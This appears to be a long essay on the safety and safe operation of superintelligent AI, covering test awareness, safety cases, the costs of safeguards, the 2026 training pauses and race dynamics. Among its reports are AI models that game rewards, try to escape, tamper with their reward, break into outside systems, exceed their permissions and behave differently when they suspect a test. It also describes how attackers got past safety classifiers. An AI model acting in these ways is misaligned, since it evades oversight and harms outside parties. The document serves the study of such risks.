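A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic investigated this in Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal signals associated with being tested. In a passage that Zvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company reports modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly going along with harmful instructions, and little effect elsewhere. Anthropic suggests that the model may behave worse when it thinks nobody is testing it, or that suspicion may be part of how it recognises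 misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real criminal. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge one leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

The effect on the 3/n rule can be calculated. Suppose a system misbehaves only when it believes that a situation is real, and then with probability p. If it mistakes a fraction m of the tests for real use, it fails in a fraction m × p of them, so n clean tests show only that

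p < 3 / (m × n).

If the system mistakes only one test in ten for real use, 3 million trials without a failure support a claim of at most one failure in 100,000, instead of one in a million. If it mistakes only one test in a million for real use, about three of those trials are informative, and the formula gives an upper limit of 100% on the failure rate, which rules out nothing. A superintelligence might well recognise tests that reliably. More trials of the same kind would then barely help, so testers would need tests that it could not distinguish from real use.

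Li and colleagues point out that awareness can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model may misbehave in a simulation where it expects no consequences. This is reassuring only if the model can reliably tell simulations from reality, which Mythos 5 failed to do in Anthropic's security incidents.

### Proofs instead of trials

A proof would avoid the need for millions of trials. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes building AI systems with three parts: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within that model. Other people or programs can check the proof. The undecidability results don't prevent this, because developers can refuse to run any system without a proof.

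The hospital's drug pump shows how this works. Suppose an AI system chooses the dose each hour, up to a cap of 10 units, and the patient's body clears a fifth of the drug each hour. If aₜ is the amount in the body after hour t and d is the next dose, then

aₜ₊₁ = 0.8 × aₜ + d.

This equation is the model of the world. The specification is that the amount never exceeds 50 units. If the patient has at most 50 units now, then an hour later they have at most 0.8 × 50 + 10 = 50, so a patient who starts with none can never exceed 50. This proof holds whether a simple timer or a superintelligence chooses the doses, and whether or not the system can tell it is being tested.

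Now suppose the patient has kidney disease and clears only a tenth of the drug each hour. At 10 units an hour, the amount in the body rises towards 100, twice the safe limit. The proof is still valid, but it assumed a patient who clears the drug faster. The main objection to formal guarantees, which Littlewood and Strigini made in 1993, is that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and the real world may not match that description. They also warned that proofs can contain errors, though they expected better tools to reduce that problem.

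The hospital can allow for sick patients by assuming the slower rate and capping the dose at 5 units. Engineers do the same when they build a bridge to carry more than its expected load. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that this works for complex software, which has no clear equivalent of load. Setting a safety margin for a general-purpose superintelligence would be harder still. A model of its effects would have to include people, markets and other computers, and the system might find a way to do harm that the modellers had left out. Someone would also have to specify what counts as harm, and the attempt to check a plan to end poverty failed on that same problem.

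Formal guarantees therefore look most promising for narrow uses with well-understood physics. They were still a research programme for general agents in late 2026. LawZero's formal argument from July 2026 gives hard guarantees only for an idealised predictor, and Anthropic's published risk assessments rely on tests, monitoring and experience with earlier models. Proofs also lack a track record. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was counting how often a "proved" property of software turned out to be false.

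### Building a safety case

Neither tests nor proofs are enough alone, so developers have to combine them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. The setting is part of the claim, so a safety case for a system in a sealed room does not cover the same system with an internet connection.

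The mathematics department could write a safety case for its sealed superintelligence. The department might claim that the chance of an irreversible catastrophe during a year of proving conjectures is below one in a million. It would argue that the system can affect the world only through its proof file, and that the file can do no harm because only a checking program reads it.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
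|---|---|---|
| Only the proof file leaves the room | Engineers inspect the hardware, and an outside team tries to get a signal out | A channel that nobody has thought of |
| The file cannot take over the checker | The checker is short, has a formal proof of its own and runs on a separate machine | A flaw in the processor that runs the checker |
| No person reads the file | Staff see only "valid" or "invalid", and the machine then deletes the file | A mathematician who wants to know why the conjecture is true and keeps a copy |

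None of these steps relies on the system's honesty, its motives or its behaviour in tests. A critic can also see which steps to challenge. For example, if the outside team gets a signal out of the room, the first step fails and the department has to stop until it repairs the room or finds another argument.

The figure of one in a million holds only if the argument is sound, and people can be wrong about that. Let a be the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, w the chance that it is flawed, and b the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. The overall chance is

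(1 − w) × a + w × b.

Suppose a is one in a million, and w and b are each 1 per cent. The total is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times what the department claimed, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Making the room secure enough to cut a to a tenth would hardly change the total, but a second team that finds flaws in the reasoning could change it a lot. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) says that expensive analyses claiming that accidents in real systems are extremely improbable are "so often wrong", and that this need not involve any wickedness.

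A safety case for an agent that runs the power grid would be much weaker. The agent has to act on the grid, so the case can't rely on isolating it and must instead claim that the agent won't misuse its access. Most of the evidence for that claim would come from tests that the agent might recognise. Anthropic's 2024 sketches of safety cases assumed a model that might be able to cause a catastrophe, deliberately do badly on tests and undermine monitoring. A safety case for a superintelligence should start from the same assumption, because an argument that holds under it doesn't depend on the system's cooperation.

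Developers have also begun to ask for evidence before training rather than before release. The attack on Hugging Face happened during an internal test, so a safety case written just before release would have come too late. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding" (quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*). OpenAI also kept many of its other workloads paused until they met a stricter security standard. In September the company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring a safety case before frontier training continues. In November Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next generation of models until January 2027. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, the company wants to raise its alignment standards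 and protect the models from theft first, and may wait longer if it is not satisfied by then.

The case is harder to write if it is required before training, because the developers have to argue about a system that doesn't exist yet. They can use evidence from smaller models and from the security of the training environment, but they can't test the finished system. Writing a case for each stage of training, and deciding after each stage whether to continue, would reduce this problem if capabilities don't jump within a stage.

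### What developers' risk reports claim

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The August 2026 edition, *Risk Report* (2026), is the closest a developer has come to a public safety case for a leading model. On misalignment, it claims, among other things, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, the report rates a catastrophe as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

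The argument therefore relies mostly on the claim that this kind of misalignment is absent. Suppose "very unlikely" means a 2 per cent chance that a model is badly misaligned, and "somewhat likely" means a 60 per cent chance that the safeguards would work against such a model. The chance that a model was badly misaligned and the safeguards would fail would then be 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8 per cent. The chance of a catastrophe would be lower, since such a model might never get an opportunity to cause one, and the 2 and 60 per cent figures are only illustrative. But a superintelligence would have greater opportunities and the safeguards against it would be weaker, so safety would depend almost entirely on how unlikely the misalignment was.

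Anthropic supports this claim partly with its experience of earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini worked out how far such experience goes. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nobody has any other information about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

After 20 well-behaved models, the formula still gives a 1 in 22 chance that the next one will misbehave, even if nobody missed a problem in the first 20. It also assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, and a superintelligence would differ from them in the respect that matters most. Anthropic has other evidence, including tests of the finished models and studies of models it deliberately trained to be misaligned. But it acknowledges in the report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

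Events have already changed one of its conclusions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released with the models, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". The company attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the security incidents. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low". The change is to Anthropic's credit, but it also shows that the earlier rating was lower than the evidence could support. Neither summary attaches a number to "low", so a reader can't compare it with a stated level of tolerable risk.

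Smaller failures have continued. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic considers them all much less severe than the earlier incidents and says they had minimal effect. These cases are weak evidence about catastrophes, but they show that Anthropic's models do not reliably stay within their permissions.

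Outsiders can dispute the conclusions more easily than they can test them. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi reviews the November release of Mythos 5.2. He tentatively accepts the "low" rating for misalignment but rejects Anthropic's judgement about how much the model speeds up AI research. He cites METR's estimate that AI had sped up this research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, though the estimate was for a different internal model. He also complains that Anthropic has not made clear which biology test results would have led it to the opposite conclusion. A safety case needs that information, because a test result supports a claim only if a different result would have counted against it.

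The August report includes Claude's review of Anthropic's own risk assessment, which may catch errors but is hardly independent. Independent checks are rare in the underlying research too. Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment and found that nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an outside replication, audit or attempt to break its main result. The sample was small and only one person coded it, so the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. Even then, most of the research that a safety case might cite would lack an outside check, which is one reason to involve third-party auditors.

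## What safe use costs

A developer that lacks the resources for outside audits, long tests and sealed rooms will go without them. Safety cost is the money, computing power, time and usefulness that people give up to make a system safer. Its four main parts are computing power for safeguards, lost useful work, delay, and staff and security. The available figures come from 2025 and 2026 and concern systems much weaker than a superintelligence. Some parts of the safety cost have fallen quickly, but others would probably rise as systems become more capable.

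### Computing power for safeguards

The best-measured safeguard is the classifier, a separate AI model that monitors exchanges between a user and a larger model and blocks dangerous material. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair that Anthropic trained to stop people from getting help with chemical weapons. One reads the user's request, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. In automated tests, the model refused more than 95 per cent of attempts to trick it with the classifiers, compared with 14 per cent without them. They increased the computing power needed to answer users by 23.7 per cent.

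Attackers later found ways around this pair. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered the pieces of a harmful question through a computer program, and others who had the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". A new classifier that read each answer together with the question was harder to fool, but it used about 50 per cent more computation than the old pair.

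The team then reduced the computing needed by checking in two stages. The first classifier reads everything and passes about a tenth of it to a better one that needs three times as much computing. Together they use 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43 per cent, of the computing that the better one would need to read everything. In the final version, the first stage is a simple calculation on numbers that the main model has already produced while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computing. Anthropic puts the total at about 1 per cent extra computing. Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction relative to their own more compute-intensive classifier, which is equivalent to about 24-fold relative to the original pair.

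Monitoring an agent for misconduct takes much more computing power than filtering chat. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitors the company introduced after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Detectors that need little computing power check every word or part of a word that a model produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning and its whole sequence of actions. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the activity being monitored. At that rate, a 100-day training run would take 120 days if all of its activity were monitored and the developer couldn't get more chips.

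A superintelligence would probably need more expensive monitors. Bengio and colleagues argued that a monitor has to be at least as capable as the agent it watches. If the monitor also cost as much to run as the agent, it would double the running cost. That would still be affordable for most purposes, because a very useful machine would be worth using at twice the price.

### Useful work lost

Safeguards also block harmless work. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers raised the refusal rate on Anthropic's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 3,800 extra refusals per million requests. Cunningham and colleagues ran the successor silently on real traffic, and it flagged 0.05 per cent of requests, or about 500 per million. Some of those 500 may have been harmful.

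These averages hide large differences between users. *BioFirewall* (2026) had three Claude models screen biological sequences, some toxins and some harmless.

| Model | Toxins it refused to examine | Harmless sequences it refused to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8 per cent | 37.6 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4 per cent | 6.6 per cent |

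A biologist who relied on Sonnet 5 for this job would have more than a third of their legitimate work refused, while most other users would never notice the safeguard. Haiku refused almost no legitimate work but approved every toxin. Opus refused nearly as many toxins as Sonnet and made about a sixth as many wrongful refusals, so a developer can sometimes reduce wrongful refusals without losing much protection. However, the test was narrow, and a refusal doesn't prove that the model detected a toxin.

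False alarms matter more for agents because a long task gives a monitor many chances to make a mistake. If a monitor wrongly stops 0.05 per cent of an agent's actions, the chance of at least one wrongful stop in 1,000 actions is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but for customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops. OpenAI gives no figure for how often this happens.

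### The pauses of 2026

Delay is harder to measure than computing power, but in 2026 two leading developers paused part of their work for safety reasons and gave some details. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face attack, and again in September after a research model gained limited internet access. Anthropic paused tests and some training after its models broke into outside computers.

| Developer | What stopped | For how long | What resumed |
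|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced in August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Training, with stronger isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI, announced in August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | The run, under new safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Training without internet access |
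| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own | Exact dates unpublished, over by 31 August | Both, with stricter isolation and live monitoring |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Most of them, though some were still on hold on 31 August |

The companies kept some work going. OpenAI said that the August pause "did not halt all research", and it continued smaller training runs and evaluations. It had also cut off its leading models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided case by case which work could restart. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

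The September pause was shorter but led to a more lasting restriction. It lasted 11 days, according to the company's dates quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI now intends to train its most capable models without internet access until it has adequate safeguards. Models trained this way may become worse at using the live internet, though OpenAI has not published an estimate of this loss.

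Anthropic had already accepted smaller delays before the summer. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. These are the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards, and staff found problems in more than 10 per cent of them, such as tasks that a model could complete only by cheating.

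Anthropic then tested what might have happened without such repairs. It trained a model on 80 flawed environments and put it through simulated security tests. The model tried to escape its enclosure, attacked simulated outside systems and was willing to tamper with its own reward. It behaved worse than all the public models Anthropic compared it with. This is some evidence that the month was worthwhile, but it comes from Anthropic itself, and the repairs didn't prevent every later security incident.

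No developer has published an audited cost for any of these pauses. OpenAI wrote that its security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no sum. The length of a pause is also a poor measure of the delay to a product. The delay may be shorter than the pause if staff use the time for other work, or longer if they need weeks afterwards to move their experiments to safer machines.

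### Staff and security

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also temporarily left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported these transfers together with the summer's pauses, but Fortune (2026) and Anthropic's own account date them to April, before the company knew about the break-ins. Each team had to meet security requirements before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

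If all 150 engineers spent three months on this, the total was about 37 working years. At an assumed $1 million a year for each engineer, that would have cost the company about $37 million. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors in February, so the bill would be roughly 0.1 per cent of that. The features that the engineers did not build were presumably a larger loss, but nobody has put a value on them.

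Part of this spending would make sense even for a company that didn't worry about misalignment, because it also protects models and customer data from thieves. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using the company's strongest models to attack the barriers around its training systems. Business Standard reports that this took a vast amount of computing power, and that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave models limited internet access. They also found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used in popular web software. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that corrected versions of Brotli are now available, so companies unconnected to OpenAI also benefited from the work.

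### What competition adds

For a company in a race, the biggest drawback of a safeguard may be the time it takes. A safeguard that extends a six-month project to nine months cuts the company's lead over its rivals by three months. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. A company that started level with the best closed models would therefore be only about one month ahead of the open ones after a three-month delay.

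But Epoch's figure doesn't measure the gap between the leading developers. If the closest closed rival is six weeks behind, a three-month delay would put the careful company six weeks behind that rival. The 11-day and two-week pauses were shorter than such a gap. It is much less clear that a company would pause alone for three months, or for the years that some safety research might need. If AI progress speeds up, each month of delay would also let rivals get further ahead.

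Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic once committed to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but withdrew that commitment in February 2026. According to Engadget, one reason Anthropic gave was a "collective action problem", in which a developer that pauses alone may let others move ahead. The company's summer pauses show that it will still accept some delay, but it decides how much.

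After OpenAI's August announcement, former board member Helen Toner argued that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards instead of waiting a fixed period. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes her and notes that market pressure will help determine how long such efforts last. Toner's standard seems better than a fixed period, because two weeks might be enough for some faults but not others. But it is also easier to abandon, because a company under pressure can persuade itself that it has done enough.

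Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this pressure mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In a simple version, two teams race to build the first powerful AI system. Each team gets a random skill level, then chooses a safety level s, both between 0 and 1. A team's speed is its skill minus its safety level, and the faster team wins. The probability that the winner avoids disaster is the winner's s. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them.

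Suppose both teams know that one is ahead in skill by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the other team has to choose a safety level below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth less than s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The team behind therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1, where Δ is its lead and e is how bad each team considers losing compared with a disaster. A longer lead or less hostility therefore makes the race safer. If each team considers losing as bad as a disaster, then e = 1, and a lead of 0.2 leaves only a 20 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. If e falls to 0.5, the chance rises to 40 per cent.

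Information can make the race more dangerous. If neither team knows its own skill or its rival's, and e = 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. If both teams know both skill levels, the leader is ahead by one third on average, and the average risk rises to 67 per cent. A team without this information can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result, but when two teams can see that they are nearly level, each has a reason to set its safety slightly below the other's, because a small cut decides the race.

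The mathematical model assumes that a single race settles everything and that more safety always means less speed, so its percentages are not forecasts. But leading developers today publish test scores and release models often, which puts them closer to the informed teams than to the ignorant ones. The model also leaves out information about whether a rival is taking the precautions it has promised. This information could help, because developers would need it before they could rely on an agreement to slow down.

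### Whether paying the cost buys safety

Researchers often call the cost of safety the "alignment tax" or "safety tax". In his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the computer scientist David Krueger says he hates the term "alignment tax" because it suggests that a developer who pays the tax will have an aligned system. Anthropic's first classifiers support his objection, because they added an overhead of 23.7 per cent and attackers still found gaps that a new system had to close.

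Krueger also criticises the claim that the tax is sometimes negative, meaning that safety work makes a system more useful. This can be true of training that makes a model follow instructions better, which companies have good reason to pay for. But much of the cost comes from finding out whether a system is safe, and customers can't tell a safe system from one that only seems safe. OpenAI, for example, gave up a product launch when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Krueger expects the danger to be greatest when systems are reliable enough to be very useful but not reliable enough to trust, because companies will then have a strong incentive to release them.

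He thinks the delay from keeping people involved in decisions will become an especially serious drawback. An organisation may take weeks to discuss a result and decide what to do next, while an AI system could make the same decision in milliseconds. A company whose AI systems did most of its research would lose most of its possible speed by waiting for human approval. This loss grows as the system becomes more capable, unlike the overhead of classifiers, which engineers have already cut to about 1 per cent.

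Krueger also argues that safety from extinction is a common good, so no company has a sufficient incentive to pay for it. He imagines a system that would earn its developer a billion dollars but has a one in a million chance of killing everyone. With about 8 billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths. At $10 million per life, the expected loss is $80 billion, or 80 times the profit, but almost all of it falls on people outside the company. A developer that considered only its own profit would use the system anyway. This argument applies even to a company with no competitors.

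### The cost of waiting

Delay can also harm everyone else. If a superintelligence could cure diseases, some people it might have saved would die during a pause. Bostrom makes this case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compares building a superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. He deliberately considers only the interests of people who are already alive.

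In his simplest comparison, people alive today have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well and ends ageing, they might have about 1,400. Let p be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. Building it then lengthens the average life if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any p below about 97 per cent.

That comparison is between building a superintelligence now and never building one. The same kind of reasoning can also support a pause. About 62 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose a superintelligence would kill everyone with a probability of 10 per cent and would otherwise prevent every death from then on. About 0.75 per cent of the people now alive would die during a one-year wait. The wait would save more people than that, on average, if it reduced the risk from 10 per cent to below about 9.3 per cent.

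Nobody knows whether a year of safety work would reduce the risk by that much, but the target is modest if researchers use the time well. Assuming that a superintelligence would prevent every death also probably overstates the harm of waiting. The case for waiting is much stronger if we count future generations, because extinction would prevent all of their lives while a year's delay would prevent very few. Bostrom concludes that, under many assumptions, the best course is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full use. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

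One worry about pausing training is that computer chips would keep accumulating, so progress would jump when training resumed. Krueger accepts that this is possible but expects the jump to be much smaller than the one a developer could make at any time if it stopped waiting for people to review its results.

Geoffrey Irving thinks a pause would cost the economy less than many people fear, because companies have barely begun to use the models they already have. He expects that if all training of new models stopped, people would keep finding better ways to use existing ones for at least ten years, with large economic benefits. This seems right for office work and programming, where customers are still learning what current models can do. The argument is weaker for patients whose diseases only a more capable system could cure. Irving acknowledges that stronger models would do more, and probably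 more cheaply, but he would still prefer the extra time.

Irving also argues that a pause lets developers use safety methods that would otherwise be too slow. A training method that is four times slower would turn a six-month project into two years, and no company in a close race would choose it. If its rivals had also paused, the company could use the slower method without falling behind. Irving suggests that methods between 2 and 10 times slower might become practical. A company that pauses alone gains much less, because its rivals keep working and the world may get superintelligence just as soon, from a developer that took fewer precautions.

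## Keeping an organisation's practice safe over time

Extra time before a superintelligence goes into use would help its developers, but its operators would still have to keep it safe every year afterwards, and even a small yearly risk adds up. By the calculation that gave the mathematics department a 3 per cent risk over thirty years, a yearly risk of 1 per cent becomes about 39 per cent over fifty years, and 0.1 per cent becomes about 5 per cent. Navaie notes that designers of commercial aircraft aim for a much lower rate, less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. A machine that met this target while running continuously for fifty years would have about a 1 in 2,300 chance of catastrophe. But Navaie offers the aircraft target only as an analogy, because AI has no long accident record for calculating such a rate.

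### Permanent safety and perpetual motion

Yampolskiy thinks nobody can keep a superintelligence safe permanently. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), he calls the goal a "perpetual safety machine" and considers it as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. He says developers would have to write the most complex software ever without a single bug at the first attempt, then keep it bug-free for a century or more while it learned, changed itself and dealt with hostile people. *Designing for perpetual control* quotes another remark of his from that year, that every new version would have to be just as safe as the last. He accepts that people might keep up for a while, but expects the gap in intelligence to become too large eventually.

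Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break arguments from the same podcast into their premises. They found that Yampolskiy's argument relies on the unstated premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. Yann LeCun, another guest, expects people to develop countermeasures as new dangers appear. For example, he imagines personal AI assistants that block manipulation by other AIs the way a filter blocks spam. According to Koçak and colleagues, the two men agree about the current state of the technology and that human extinction would be unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

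The comparison with perpetual motion is too strong. Physicists rule out perpetual motion because it would require creating energy from nothing, but no known law sets a minimum yearly risk from a superintelligence. Safety might last as long as people keep working on it, just as a clock can run for centuries if somebody keeps winding it. Safe use doesn't require bug-free software either. In the mathematics department's sealed room, for example, most bugs would only spoil a proof.

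Yampolskiy is right that people can't accept a fixed risk forever, because any constant yearly risk eventually adds up to near certainty. To use a superintelligence indefinitely, people would have to keep lowering the yearly risk.

| Risk in the first year | What happens to it | Chance of catastrophe within fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | Stays the same | About 39 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | Stays the same | About 5 per cent |
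| 1 per cent | Falls by a tenth each year | About 9.5 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | Rises by a tenth each year | About 70 per cent |

In the third row, the total never exceeds 10 per cent however long people use the system, because the yearly risks add up to 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.1. The fourth row starts with a tenth of that risk and ends up far worse. So a good first year is less reassuring than evidence that the risk is going down.

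The risk could fall if engineers removed faults faster than changes to the system introduced new ones, if researchers found better ways to inspect it, or if operators gave up its most dangerous uses. It could rise if the system became more capable, if more people got access to it, or if staff grew careless. A system that keeps rewriting itself could easily end up in the fourth row. Operators could instead freeze one version and use it for decades, but they would fall behind competitors, and experienced staff would still retire.

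### What operators learn from doing the work

Some of what experienced staff know is hard to write down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who define explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols, and so can store, copy and pass on without meeting. Tacit knowledge is practical knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can. Most people who can ride a bicycle couldn't explain how, and nobody teaches a child to ride with a list of instructions.

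MacKenzie and Spinardi argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that building a nuclear bomb also depends on tacit knowledge. They summarised their evidence for newspaper readers in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995). In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave their project top priority, but they took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

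The sociologists Mackenzie and Spinardi interviewed nuclear weapons designers at two American laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. The designers used programs of up to a million lines on the world's most powerful supercomputer, but insisted that these did not replace human judgement. In 1995 the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling fast. Mackenzie and Spinardi argue that if the designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would partly uninvent nuclear weapons, and anyone who wanted them again would have to repeat much of the original work.

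It is unclear how much of the Soviet delay came from missing practical knowledge, because the country also had to produce plutonium after a devastating war. Mackenzie and Spinardi accept that someone willing to take short cuts could build a crude bomb fairly quickly.

A later case isolates the effect better. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the government lost the knowledge needed to make Fogbank, a material in one of its warheads. The responsible agency had produced Fogbank in the 1980s, but when it needed more in 2000, it had few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The agency planned two years of trial production to relearn the method, but the new factory opened about a year late, which halved that time. The agency spent $69 million on Fogbank problems, and the first refurbished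 warhead was a year late. According to GAO, the agency had already learned from an earlier programme that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

### Gaining experience before mistakes become irreversible

Operators of a superintelligence would also need practical knowledge, such as a sense of which odd results deserve a closer look. Weapons designers could learn from test explosions because a failed test didn't prevent the next one. After the United States ended underground testing in 1992, its weapons laboratories tried to train a new generation to maintain weapons without testing them, using simulations and data from the 1950s and 1960s (Gusterson, 2005). Even a new glue in an ageing warhead could frighten a design team. But those trainees could learn from people who had seen real tests, while the first operators of a superintelligence would have no such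 teachers.

Before using a superintelligence, operators could spend years with weaker systems, where they could probably repair any mistakes they made. They could then give the superintelligence only tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematical proofs. But a superintelligence might fail in ways that no weaker system does, and operators could not learn from running it in isolation how it would behave when controlling a power grid.

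Staff would need time to learn how each system behaves before the next one arrived. They had little time in September 2026, when Anthropic released two leading models three weeks apart. They would also need to see failures, because a year without any would teach them very little about how to recognise one.

### Two theories of accidents

Researchers call organisations that run a hazardous technology for years with far fewer serious accidents than people expected high-reliability organisations. In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, studied American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. A carrier's crew lands jets on a short, moving deck full of fuel and weapons, and many of the sailors are young and soon leave. The group found that even the most junior sailor on deck had the authority and the duty to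 stop flight operations if they saw a danger. Sailors didn't get into trouble for stopping a landing unnecessarily. In hectic periods, decisions passed from the senior officer to whoever knew most about the problem.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) summarises what later researchers found in such organisations. Staff treat small irregularities as information about the whole system, and managers reward maintenance as well as invention. After a failure, investigators try to improve the system before they look for someone to blame. People also have overlapping duties, so they check one another's work.

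The US Navy has long run one such programme, SUBSAFE, which controls the quality of work on submarine hulls. According to Kroll and colleagues, the only submarine lost in an accident since the programme began was the *USS Scorpion*. The Navy had cut safety-critical work from the submarine's overhaul to get it back into service faster.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was much less hopeful. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that some technologies are both complex and tightly coupled, and that small failures in them will sooner or later combine into a serious accident, however well people run them. By complex he meant that the parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't see, and by tightly coupled that one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Perrow added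 that the two properties call for opposite kinds of management, because complexity requires people on the spot to improvise, while tight coupling requires them to follow central instructions exactly.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a series of near-disasters in the records, although the absence of an accidental nuclear war had seemed to support the more hopeful theory. One happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned this alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer stopped them on the runway.

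The alarm was a safety device, and it created a danger of its own. Suppose an accident has a 10 per cent chance of happening without safeguards. Each safeguard stops nine in ten of the accidents that get past the others, but also adds a 0.1 per cent chance of a new kind of accident. With k safeguards the risk is about

10% × 0.1ᵏ + 0.1% × k.

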